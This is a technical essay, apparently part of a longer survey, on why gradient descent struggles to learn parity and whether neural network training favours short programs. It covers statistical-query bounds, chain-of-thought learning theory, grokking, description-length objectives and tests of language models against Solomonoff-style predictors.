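Here G² bounds the mean squared length of ∇f. With 30 bits, changing the subset typically changes the gradient by at most G/32,768. A gradient estimated from B random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so B must reach about a billion, roughly the number of possible 30-bit inputs, before the effect of the subset is as large as the noise. With 64 bits, the effect is about 256 times smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit floating-point number of size G.

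Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to express every parity of d bits. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it never rose above chance. The bound would also apply to a wider or deeper network unless its slopes were enormous.

### The statistical-query bound

In 1998 Michael Kearns generalised this kind of argument with the statistical-query model. The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data to within τ, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the expected loss fits this model because each gradient is a list of such averages.

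To learn every parity of d bits, an algorithm of this kind needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small τ, because one query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² parities (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). With τ = 0.001, one query covers about a million of the 1.8 × 10^19 parities on 64 bits, so testing them all would take about 18 trillion queries.

The bound assumes that all inputs are equally likely. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that networks can learn parities efficiently under some other input distributions. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) identifies two further weaknesses. The bound allows the errors in the answers to be adversarial, whereas the noise in real training is random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which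 does not explain why networks struggle with one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits.

Shoshani and Shamir closed both gaps for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights and random noise at each step. They analysed training the network to maximise the correlation between its output and the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits. If the subset is sufficiently large, the correlation stays exponentially close to zero unless the number of steps is exponential in the subset's size. The network could express this parity with one more hidden unit than the subset has bits.

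The theorem's constants are loose. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and a noise variance of 1/d, it applies only to subsets of about 1,600 bits or more, while in experiments training fails at around 30 bits. In the theorem, the noise at each step has the same variance as the starting weights.

Its proof shows why the starting weights matter. The gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with a function that indicates which inputs activate a hidden unit. For Gaussian weights, this correlation is usually exponentially small in the size of the subset. If all the weights are equal, it can be as large as about one over the square root of that size. Shoshani and Shamir note that Abbe and Boix-Adsera used integer starting weights and an unusual activation function to learn parities slightly better than chance.

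### Small subsets and hidden progress

Small subsets are easier because there are fewer of them. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the gradient can change by up to G/140 from one subset to another.

Barak and colleagues show how the relevant inputs can be found from the gradient. In a small example, one ReLU unit has five inputs, each +1 or −1, and all its weights start at 1. The target is the product of the first two inputs, which is their parity in this notation. If training rewards correlation with the target, the gradient of the loss is −3/16 for the weights on the two relevant inputs and +1/16 for the other three. A gradient descent step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest, which separates the two groups even though a single unit cannot compute the target.

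This difference shrinks as the subset grows. For k relevant bits out of n, it is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it above the sampling noise takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. That is 2,500 examples for three bits out of 50, but 10^18 for ten bits out of 100. In principle, a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify those ten bits.

Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network learned the target within 100,000 steps in experiments with up to 30 inputs and four relevant bits. They tested ReLU networks, transformers and even single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

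Several observations count against a lucky guess as the explanation for this pattern. None of a million training runs succeeded unusually early, whereas some random searches would have. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. The weights also moved steadily towards the solution while accuracy remained at chance, which is the "hidden progress" in the paper's title.

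The chance that a random network correlates noticeably with any given sparse parity shrinks exponentially as n grows. Guess and Check would therefore need exponentially many draws to find a network that correlates even weakly with the target, while the number of steps SGD needed grew roughly as a power of n for fixed k. Gradient descent can thus find a function with very little volume if the gradient points towards it.

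The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks requires starting weights of +1 and −1 and batches of about n^k examples, but in experiments Gaussian weights and batches of one also worked. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs about d^(k−1) examples for d inputs. This essentially matches the statistical-query limit, so better tuning cannot remove the exponent k from methods that use only averages.

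### Networks built to run a learning algorithm

SGD with a batch size of one does not average over examples, so each gradient can contain every bit of the current example. This is enough information for Gaussian elimination.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) used this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* to prove that SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. They constructed a network whose starting weights include the algorithm's circuitry and a memory. As SGD processes the examples one by one, its updates store information in the memory and carry out the algorithm's steps. The starting weights do not depend on the target, so the network can learn any parity. The construction also tolerates some noise.

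Full gradient descent cannot do the same. Abbe and Sandon prove that it fails on random parities for every network of polynomial size and every choice of starting weights, if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10) and n is large enough. Averaging over all examples mixes their information, and a tiny amount of noise hides what remains.

The boundary between the two cases depends on numerical precision as well as batch size. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), SGD with gradients rounded to multiples of ρ can imitate any learner when the batch has fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples, which is 128 for ρ = 2^−10. When the batch size is far above log(n)/ρ², or about a million times log n for the same ρ, SGD is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries.

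Gradient descent can therefore learn parity in some settings. The difficulty comes from ordinary architectures and starting weights, and from the combination of averaging with noise. But the universality theorem gives little reason to expect ordinary training to succeed, because it uses a network designed to contain a working learner from the start. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm this way.

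For ordinary random weights, they conjecture that both SGD and full gradient descent will fail to learn the target in a polynomial number of steps, even without added noise, if the target is too weakly correlated with the outputs of random networks. The correlation is too weak when its square, averaged over all random networks, shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. If the conjecture is true, the functions that random networks compute constrain what training can learn, though less directly than the volume hypothesis proposes.

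### Does local search approximate the posterior?

Lucius Bushnaq's slides presented SGD as a low-compute approximation to Bayesian learning over weights. A Bayesian learner would use the posterior, which is the prior over weights reweighted by how well they fit the data. In the discussion by Bushnaq and colleagues, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob objected that a local search cannot reach many of the good solutions in the posterior. Hänni compared training to evolution, where wheels are hard to reach even though the idea of a wheel is simple.

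In Vaintrob's more precise version of the objection, a network at each point in training favours the most efficient solution among small modifications of its current one. It can therefore learn a solution only if a "learning story" connects that solution to a generic starting point. Vaintrob suggested that a network that already had concepts of language and logic might solve parity in polynomial time, but that it would take a more elaborate route and end at a different solution from the one a Bayesian learner would favour.

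Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal, but gave local search a larger role than Hänni did. He thought a learner can use many small fits to learn rules about what to try next, and that these rules may eventually include logical reasoning. Over a long period, the learner's path may then look nothing like a local search. Hänni thought people mostly invent mathematical concepts by thinking about which concepts they need, and that tools, language and logic are more central to intelligence than anything like SGD.

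Parity is an example of how far the posterior and SGD can diverge. A hidden layer of 32 ReLU units can compute the parity of 32 bits out of 64, so the bound by Buzaglo and colleagues on the volume of functions that a narrow network can compute applies. If the student has 1,000 hidden units and 64 possible values per weight, at least a 2^−24,492 share of its settings compute the target. Guess and Check would then reach an error below 5% with about 340,000 examples, a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. It would need an infeasible number of guesses, but the posterior would favour good solutions. The Bayesian sampler that failed on the parity of seven bits had at most 128 inputs to learn from, far too few for this guarantee.

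Hänni later wrote in a comment that Bayesian learning with a network is typically a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, and was unsure whether it generalises as well. The image experiments in which SGD and random sampling found similar functions do not refute this. A network that detects one useful feature of an image already beats chance, so improvements can accumulate, whereas a network that uses only some of the relevant bits in a parity task does no better than chance. Vaintrob's account is compatible with both the image and parity results, but the idea that SGD samples from the posterior explains only the image results.

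Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn. Each one has a short program and a short secret key, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones without the key. A small circuit can compute it, so in a large enough network it occupies some volume of the weight space. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing time would eventually identify it. SGD will almost never find it, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no other efficient method will either. Abbe and colleagues argue more generally that if SGD always found the best weights, it could learn every efficiently computable function, which those assumptions rule out. Any practical training method must therefore depart from the posterior on some targets with short programs. Parity differs because an efficient method can learn it, although ordinary gradient descent fails to.

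### Many easy targets in place of one hard one

Extra labels for intermediate steps can give gradient descent the signal for partial progress that it was missing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, to predict the parity of the k slopes. With only the final label, progress slowed sharply as k grew and eventually stopped. When they also trained part of the same network to classify each line, it learned much faster, and they trained it for only 2,500 steps instead of 20,000.

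Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, apply the same idea to a hidden subset of bits. They arrange the relevant bits in a binary tree. The model first computes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then combines the results in pairs until one value remains. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, the model computes 30 intermediate values and the final parity, each from two earlier values.

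If the training data contain only the final label, the learner must find the right subset of 32 bits among 1.8 × 10^18 possibilities. If the data also contain every intermediate value, it has only 2,016 possible pairs to choose from at the first step and 4,371 at the last. The right pair is also easy to distinguish, because the product of its two inputs matches that step's label in all of 100,000 examples. For a wrong pair, the number of matches usually differs from the number of mismatches by only a few hundred.

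Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn all these steps in a single gradient update, using slightly more than d² examples. The proof relies on teacher forcing, where the model receives the correct earlier values during training instead of its own predictions. Without teacher forcing, an error in an early step carries into every step that depends on it. They show that the model can still learn in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits, if a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce informative values. This version also compares every intermediate value with its correct label.

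The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. When 32 of the bits were relevant, the model trained only on final labels stopped improving almost immediately, with nearly uniform attention and an output close to zero. A multilayer transformer did no better. Intermediate labels alone reduced the errors on the early steps, but the model became unstable before it solved the last step. With either teacher forcing or the filter, the model learned the whole task.

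The model's design helped it substantially. A fixed function in the feedforward layer already computes the parity of two inputs, and attention depends only on position, so training only has to find the right pairs. The proved advantage of intermediate steps is also smaller than the experiments suggest. Learning from final labels needs more than a polynomial number of steps when there are exponentially many examples, but with polynomially many examples, the theorem rules out success only within a particular polynomial number of steps. Both results allow adversarial errors in the gradient.

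Writing the intermediate labels also requires knowing the hidden subset, so the labels contain parts of the answer as well as making the search easier.

### Learning a program from its trace

The same benefit extends well beyond parity. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that reads a string and adds one token to it, T times in a row. The last token is the answer. A learner trains on either whole chains or only prompts and answers, and must then predict the answers to new prompts.

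A visible chain of 1,000 tokens gives the learner 1,000 ordinary examples of next-token prediction. If an efficient method can find a generator that fits such examples, it can also learn the long computation. A learner that sees only the answers has to work out the intermediate steps itself.

Joshi and colleagues prove that hiding the intermediate steps can make an easy learning problem intractable. In their example, the generator computes a weighted sum of the last d bits and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. Linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time when the steps are visible. But no polynomial-time method can learn the task from answers alone, under standard cryptographic assumptions such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. About d² examples contain enough information in either case, so the obstacle is computation.

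For Turing machines, each token in the chain records one step of the machine's run, as in the proofs that chain of thought is Turing-complete. Every step therefore reveals one entry of the machine's rule table, and learning the machine from traces amounts to filling in that table. A machine with six states and three tape symbols has 18 entries. If it can write two of those symbols and move left, move right or stay put, each entry has 36 possible values.

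There are about 10^28 such tables. Joshi and colleagues' general bound implies that about 2,700 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% confidence, whether the machine runs for 100 steps or a billion. The number of examples depends on program length, as one would expect from a program prior. This result relies on using the same generator at every step. Eran Malach's earlier theory allowed a different generator at each step, as in a circuit with separate gates, and in that setting the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

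Classes with infinitely many generators need another measure of size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which a class can assign every possible combination of labels. For a class of VC dimension D, Joshi and colleagues' bounds on the number of examples grow as D log T with visible chains and as DT with answers alone. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that with visible chains the number of examples need not depend on T. With answers alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear in T can occur, depending on the class.

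*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) analyses in theory a simple method that trains several generators on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. A single generator that fits the training chains can need a number of examples that grows with log T, where T is the chain length, because one mistake anywhere ruins its chain. Voting tolerates individual mistakes as long as most generators are right at each step. For binary tokens, the number of examples this method needs has the best possible dependence on VC dimension, accuracy and confidence. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 16 generators are enough.

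All three theories assume that the learner can find a generator that fits every token in the training data, but none proves that gradient descent would find one in an ordinary transformer. Their results also cover only prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they do not guarantee length generalisation.

### When nobody supplies the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model often has no correct chains to learn from. It writes its own, and training rewards those that end in the right answer, which makes similar chains more likely. The model must therefore write useful steps before training can reinforce them.

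Parity makes this very difficult for a model that starts from random weights. A chain that computes the parity of any wrong subset is right half the time, even if the subset contains 31 of the 32 relevant bits and no others, so its average reward is the same as for guessing. The expected update is again an average over prompts and answers, so the statistical-query bound applies under the same assumptions about noise. Writing a chain of thought gives the model enough running time to compute parity, but the model still has to learn which bits to use.

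Joshi and colleagues' cryptographic result also applies to reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on the final answer and the model starts with no knowledge of the task. Their theorem covers every efficient method that learns from prompts and answers, and such a reward provides no information beyond those prompts and answers. Rewarding each correct step would avoid this limit, but a person or program would have to judge the steps.

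A language model already trained on human text, by contrast, may have learned about linear equations and may occasionally write out Gaussian elimination when it sees a list of examples. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, rewarding correct answers can make it use that method more often. The model then only has to pick the procedure that fits the problem from those it learned in earlier training, and the gradual path that Vaintrob described can start from those procedures.

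## What trained networks learn when a short program exists

Gradient descent struggles with hidden parities, but it finds a compact algorithm on some other tasks. Many researchers at AI labs suspect that deep learning works because training is an efficient search for compact algorithms that explain the data. In a discussion at the launch of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's Dan Selsam said that learning from unlabelled text works because of compression, and called Solomonoff induction the ideal intelligence. The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a small network that learned to add.

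### An algorithm made of sines and cosines

In addition modulo 113, counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on part of the table for an operation like this first memorise the training examples and fail on all the others. Much later, accuracy on the unseen examples suddenly rises to nearly 100%. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned after training on addition modulo 113 with about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

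The network places each number a on a circle by storing cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few frequencies k. Later layers multiply these values and combine them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which turns addition into rotation. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly the sum, over the frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every term equals 1 at the right answer, and the terms partly cancel at a wrong answer. For example, with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

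Weight decay can explain why the network switches from memorising to using sines and cosines, because they need less total weight than a memorised table. A better fit to the data cannot explain the switch, because the memorising network already had almost the lowest possible training loss. The new solution forms gradually, before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. Learning even one frequency narrows down the answer, so gradient descent gets a signal for partial progress, which it does not get when learning the parity of many bits.

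The new solution is more compact. A list of the 3,831 memorised answers takes about 26,000 bits, while five frequencies take about 30 bits plus a fixed recipe for using them. But addition modulo 113 also has a circuit of fewer than 200 gates, so the experiment cannot distinguish a bias towards short programs from a bias towards small circuits. The network has no loop, and it stores separate sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers. All inputs have the same length, so the network cannot be tested on longer ones.

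Evidence from larger networks has the same limitation. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found edge detectors that many later units reused, and a dog-head detector that combined detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. This solution is a circuit by the definitions used here, although supporters of the hypothesis often count any solution built from small, reusable parts as a program. In the addition experiment, the architecture, the objective and the search all worked, but the task needed no loop.

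### Loops learned from short strings

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) was the first large study of loops. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 500. They grouped the tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them, whether a fixed number of states, a stack or a tape.

Plain recurrent networks handled long inputs on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, including parity. LSTMs could also count. Only networks with an added stack or tape did well on tasks that need one. The other networks failed on those tasks because of their architecture, since many of them fitted the training data perfectly and more training did not help.

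Very short strings in the training data probably explain why the recurrent networks succeeded on parity, despite the failures at around 30 bits described earlier. Gradient descent can easily learn the parity of two bits, and a recurrent network uses the same weights on every bit. Once it has learned the body of the loop from short strings, it has little left to learn about long ones. The task also used every bit, so the networks didn't have to find out which bits mattered.

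Transformers did little better than chance on the parity of long strings, partly because longer inputs have position numbers that never appeared in training. In 2023 Ruoss and colleagues drew the position numbers at random from a much larger range during training, which raised accuracy on the same 15 tasks by an average of 12 percentage points. In 2024 Fan and colleagues trained a transformer that looped over its layers, using only final answers. It learned parity, among other tasks, and worked on longer inputs, though they had to supply the number of passes each input needed during training. The objective and the optimiser were ordinary, so the main obstacle for the plain transformer was probably its architecture.

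Gradient descent also has a strong bias of its own in recurrent networks. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks on a task with two noisy input streams and a cue that shows which stream to add up. They trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and all of them learned the same solution. Each network stores the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, with a separate line for each cue.

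Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the first network's activity. These networks solved the task with oscillations instead. Across the study's tasks, the alternative solutions sometimes did better than the usual one under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The bias is therefore towards simple dynamics, which need not implement the shortest program or generalise best.

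### A correct counter that training moves away from

Counting is a harder test because the hidden state has to hold a number of any size. The standard task uses the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A short program adds 1 to a counter for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and predicts the end of the string when the counter reaches zero.

In 2024 Lan, Chemla and Katzir set the weights of an LSTM by hand so that it followed this program. They showed that the correct network is not a minimum of the usual loss, even with either of the two standard penalties on weight size added. It became a minimum when they replaced the objective with description length.

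A finite sample always contains chance patterns, and a network can lower the usual loss by fitting them. Suppose each string stops adding a's with probability 0.3 at every step, and the longest string in the training data has 20 a's. After 20 a's, the next symbol in the data is always b. The correct network gives that b a probability of 0.3, which adds 1.7 bits to its loss. A network with a special rule for the twentieth a can save nearly all of this. A description-length objective also counts the bits needed to state the rule, which will almost certainly be more than the 1.7 bits it could save.

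Penalties on large weights can make an LSTM count less accurately. An exact count requires gates that are almost fully open or fully closed, which takes large weights. Smaller weights make the counter leak. If a simple counter keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count falls below one half, it gets every string right up to n = 22 and fails from n = 23. The fault does not show up in a training set that stops at n = 20.

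Abudy and colleagues extended this work in 2025. According to Shaw and colleagues, Abudy's group started recurrent networks from perfect solutions to several algorithmic tasks and found that the standard penalties pushed the weights away from those solutions, while a description-length penalty did not. The description-length penalty encodes each weight as a fraction, so 1/2 has a much shorter description than 4,983/10,000.

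In both studies, the architecture could express the right answer and the search started from it, so the fault was in the objective. This does not contradict Musat's theorem that weight decay can select a nearly shortest program, because weights in that theorem have a smallest possible size above zero, so a penalty cannot shrink them little by little. The better objective is hard to use with gradient descent, because the length of a weight written as a fraction jumps as the weight changes, leaving no slope to follow.

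### Parity with a description-length objective

The objective that Shaw and colleagues designed does have a slope, and its minimum is provably close to the shortest description that the network's time and memory allow. They tested it on the parity of whole strings, training on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits and testing on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

The network was a transformer encoder with 42 layers, each with two attention heads and 512 hidden units. To find out what a good solution would score, the researchers wrote a parity program and compiled it into weights. The program runs the usual parity loop, moving along the string one position per layer, so the network could not go far beyond 40 bits without more layers. It does not simulate a Turing machine, and it leaves the 20 extra tokens that could hold a program effectively unused.

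Shaw and colleagues compared this network with two that started from random weights:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy, 1–20 bits | Accuracy, 21–40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not counted | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled from the program | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

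With the ordinary loss, the network does little better than guessing on longer strings because of the objective. Its total loss over 100,000 labels is already within 25 bits of a perfect score, so changing the network could barely reduce it.

If networks are judged by description length, the search is at fault. The compiled weights score more than 3,000 times better than the trained ones, and the architecture can hold them, but training from random weights never came close to them. The trained network does not even compress its data usefully, since listing the 100,000 labels without a model would take 100,000 bits, about a twenty-eighth of what the weights take.

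The result also depended on the optimiser. The figures in the table are for Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Plain SGD found weights that took slightly fewer bits (2.4 million) but hardly fitted the labels and scored 49.6% on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues did not exhaustively search starting distributions or training schedules, so a better choice of these may exist.

To see what went wrong, they tried a much smaller problem, in which a network with 16 hidden units copies four input bits to four outputs. Weights set by hand took 99 bits in total and made no errors. The best result from random starting weights was 337 bits.

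That result came from training with the penalty on the weights reduced a hundredfold. With the full penalty, the network hardly learned anything. Its weights took only 3 bits to encode, but the labels took 2,640, and its accuracy was 54%. Training on the true objective therefore gave a much worse value of that objective than training with the reduced penalty, a clear sign that the optimiser was getting stuck.

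A possible reason is the shape of the prior over the weights, which training adjusts. The prior has several narrow peaks in the hand-set solution, but in the trained network it had collapsed into one broad peak, so every precise weight takes many bits to encode.

Shaw and colleagues call the collapse only one possible cause of the failure. It could happen because random starting weights form a single bell-shaped cluster, which a prior with one broad peak fits best. Such a prior doesn't favour moving a weight towards one of several separate values, so separate peaks never form. This account comes from a tiny network with no loop, and nobody has shown that the same process stopped the 42-layer transformer.

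### Training on the outputs of random programs

Another approach keeps the usual loss and changes the data. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the outputs of random programs, limiting the programs' length and running time. If short programs generate more of the data, the predictor with the lowest average loss is a mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often they occur. As the limits rise, this mixture approaches Solomonoff's.

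The larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. In 2025 Peter Bloem found similar gains with data from random computations, and showed that networks trained first on this data learned faster and generalised better on real data.

These results are encouraging, but they do not establish how close the networks came to the ideal mixture. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, point out that Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compute the ideal predictions and so could compare their networks only with a loose bound on the loss.

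A network that is nearly optimal on average can also be very bad at predicting the output of particular programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total expected loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. Its total squared error on the output of a program with prior weight w is at most proportional to

log(1/w) + η/w

The ideal mixture has only the first term, which is roughly the program's length K. The second term is roughly η × 2^K, so it doubles with each extra bit of program length.

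The proof that the second term can be this large uses a sequence with a rare opening. Suppose the opening has probability 2^−20 under the mixture and η is 0.01 bits. The predictor could then guess at random for the next 10,485 symbols. This adds at most one bit of loss per symbol, but only in about one sequence in a million, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. On this sequence, the total squared error is more than 5,000.

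A real network need not make its errors in the worst place. Li and Teng prove that the extra error, averaged over programs in their training proportions, is only proportional to η. They also show that training more often on rare but important programs gives better protection. For the networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the objective was right in that its exact minimum is the desired mixture. The search is the weak point, because stopping slightly short of that minimum removes most of the guarantee for longer programs.

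### Do language models predict like a mixture of programs?

Language models train on human text instead of the outputs of random programs. Wan and Mei (2025) nevertheless argue, in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, that minimising the usual loss approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates his method. Two 2026 studies tested such claims on sets of programs small enough that the researchers could compute the ideal predictions exactly.

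Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, listed 177,591 programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a fixed block of up to five digits, and others compute each digit from the previous one or two. A program that repeats one digit forever takes 3.58 bits to state and the most complex programs take 20.43, so the simplest get about 117,000 times as much weight as the most complex.

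The main test uses the same kind of loss bound that makes Solomonoff's method valuable. A mixture can fall behind any predictor it includes by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's weight in the mixture. The test used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code for comparison, which estimates the chance of each digit from how often it has appeared so far and ignores all other patterns. A mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 10% can fall behind it by at most 3.32 bits.

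Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of open language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best model fell 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. Over 256 digits, the gap stopped growing at 7 to 13 bits for the three models closest to the limit, but kept growing for three others followed for as long.

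The limit of 3.32 bits is not a fair test of whether a predictor resembles Solomonoff's, because it comes from the decision to give the KT code a weight of 10%. A mixture of the 177,591 programs alone would do far worse than any language model, because it would give zero probability, and therefore infinite loss, to any sequence that none of them produces. Solomonoff's own mixture includes the KT code, but its weight there depends on the length of the code's program, which could easily be more than 13 bits. The three models that levelled off are therefore compatible with a mixture of this kind, as Zenil and colleagues partly acknowledge. The models whose excess loss keeps growing are better evidence against the claim.

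The same objection applies to a small network trained on samples from the 177,591 programs. It fell 112 bits behind the KT code and was still losing about 5 bits per digit. If its training data contained only orderly sequences, training did not push it to make less confident predictions on disorderly ones.

A second measurement tested whether the models' losses grow with program length as the mixture's do, but the results are too unstable to show any effect of model size. On a scale where 0 matches the mixture and 1 matches the KT code, one family of models went from 1.42 to 0.08 as size increased, while another went from 0.70 to 1.63. Putting spaces between the digits changed one model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. The measurement also excludes the probability a model gives to tokens other than the three digits, which was 83% for one model.

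Ozelim and Zenil used programs with real loops. Their machine has a tape of bits and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, begin a loop and end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, gave shorter programs more weight, and calculated the exact probabilities that a Bayesian learner would assign after seeing some examples. They showed language models the same examples and compared the models' probabilities with the exact ones.

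The baseline predictor chose at random between 0, 1 and stopping at every step. Random programs on a machine that can print but cannot loop give the same predictions. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the exact probabilities than this baseline, although some models in the study answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. Larger models gave more correct answers but did not come closer to the exact probabilities.

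The errors look more like copying than like a preference for simple programs. Among wrong answers, 41% repeated the output of an earlier example word for word, and only 2.8% were the ideal learner's most probable answer. As more examples arrived, the models also lost one solved task for every two they gained, while the ideal learner lost one for every nine and always recovered it.

Ozelim and Zenil conclude that the models' predictions resemble those of a loop-free machine, or simple statistics of recent symbols, more than those of a machine with loops. The evidence is stronger for the comparison with simple statistics, since predictors that use only symbol frequencies scored about as well as the models. A model can be further from the exact answer than the baseline is without being close to the baseline.

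The choice of machine matters a great deal at this scale because thirteen instructions amount to about 30 bits, and translating from one universal machine to another could take as many. The prompt said that a fixed program had produced the examples but did not describe the machine, so a model that favoured programs that are short on a different machine would score badly even if it reasoned perfectly. The researchers also chose tasks with a balanced range of output lengths, which made their ideal learner poor at predicting when an output would end. On one of the two kinds of task, most of the disagreement with the ideal learner was about where outputs ended. But even when they scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs were further from the ideal learner than the baseline was.

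Zenil and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective, arguing that the usual loss makes a model fit its data and does not weight programs by length. That is true of the loss alone, but the work on random programs used the same loss, and the minimum of that loss was the desired mixture. The training data made the difference. Even an ideal Solomonoff learner trained on internet text would no longer predict strings of digits from program length alone, because it would have learned how people use digits.

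The architecture may also have limited the models. In the test with three digits, the probabilities came from a single pass through the layers, so the models could not use the loop that chain of thought provides. Neither study can separate these causes from a failure of the search. To help separate them, Ozelim and Zenil suggest describing the machine and its prior in the prompt and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

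## What each answer would change in how networks are trained

If language models do not predict like a mixture of short programs, the remedy depends on the cause. Looped networks may have a program prior that ordinary training follows, in which case developers mainly need to use loops. Looped networks may instead have a prior that stays close to a circuit prior, or gradient descent may fail to find short programs even when they are the best solutions.

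### If training follows a program prior

In this case, the length of a good predictor limits the total number of mistakes, even if the inputs change. Suppose a 1,000-bit program labels every input correctly as 0 or 1. Bushnaq's bound then limits the total loss of a learner that averages over programs to 1,000 bits. Each time the learner predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss, so it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however many inputs it sees.

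Training produces a single network, not an average. Suppose every network gives a definite answer, and training draws one at random, by volume, from those that fit all the labels so far. If networks making up a fraction m of that volume mislabel the next input, the chance of a mistake is m, while the average of the networks' predictions loses −log₂(1 − m) bits, which is at least 1.44m. If the average loses at most 1,000 bits in total and training redraws the network after every label, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1,000/1.44, or about 693.

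Suppose the averaging learner loses 900 bits on 50,000 short strings and is then given long ones. It can make at most 100 more mistakes on the long strings and everything after them combined. If it had lost only 200 bits on the short strings, it could still make up to 800. An easy training set therefore guarantees less about later inputs. Under a circuit prior, if the function's circuit takes 12.8 million bits to describe, the limit is 12.8 million mistakes, which is useless for most purposes.

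The guarantee covers only a learner that keeps learning, so developers would need to keep collecting labels after deployment and retrain when the inputs change. They could also tighten the bound by ruling out inputs that will never occur. Goodfire gives the example of an image classifier that will never receive images above a certain brightness.

Nobody knows whether the relevant number is 1,000 bits in practice. Goodfire asks whether noisy gradient descent, already used to estimate the learning coefficient, could also estimate a trained network's description length. If it can, reducing the overhead in Bushnaq's construction would become a practical goal for people who design architectures.

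### If the prior stays closer to circuits

The designer then has to build in repetition by sharing weights, as in the shorter descriptions of Rule 110. But they must know in advance what repeats, because sharing weights across the pixels of an image does not help with a calculation that repeats over time.

Chain of thought is more flexible, but the model has to learn which steps to write from the training data or the reward. If developers use neither method, the training set has to cover every input length that matters.

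### If training misses the short programs

If gradient descent cannot find short programs, a better objective is not enough, as in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues. The search method has to change, and several existing methods do not use gradients.

In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber searched for short programs that write a network's weights. His search drew instructions at random, which made short programs more likely to appear, and it gave more probable programs more time to run. It then tested each resulting network on the training examples.

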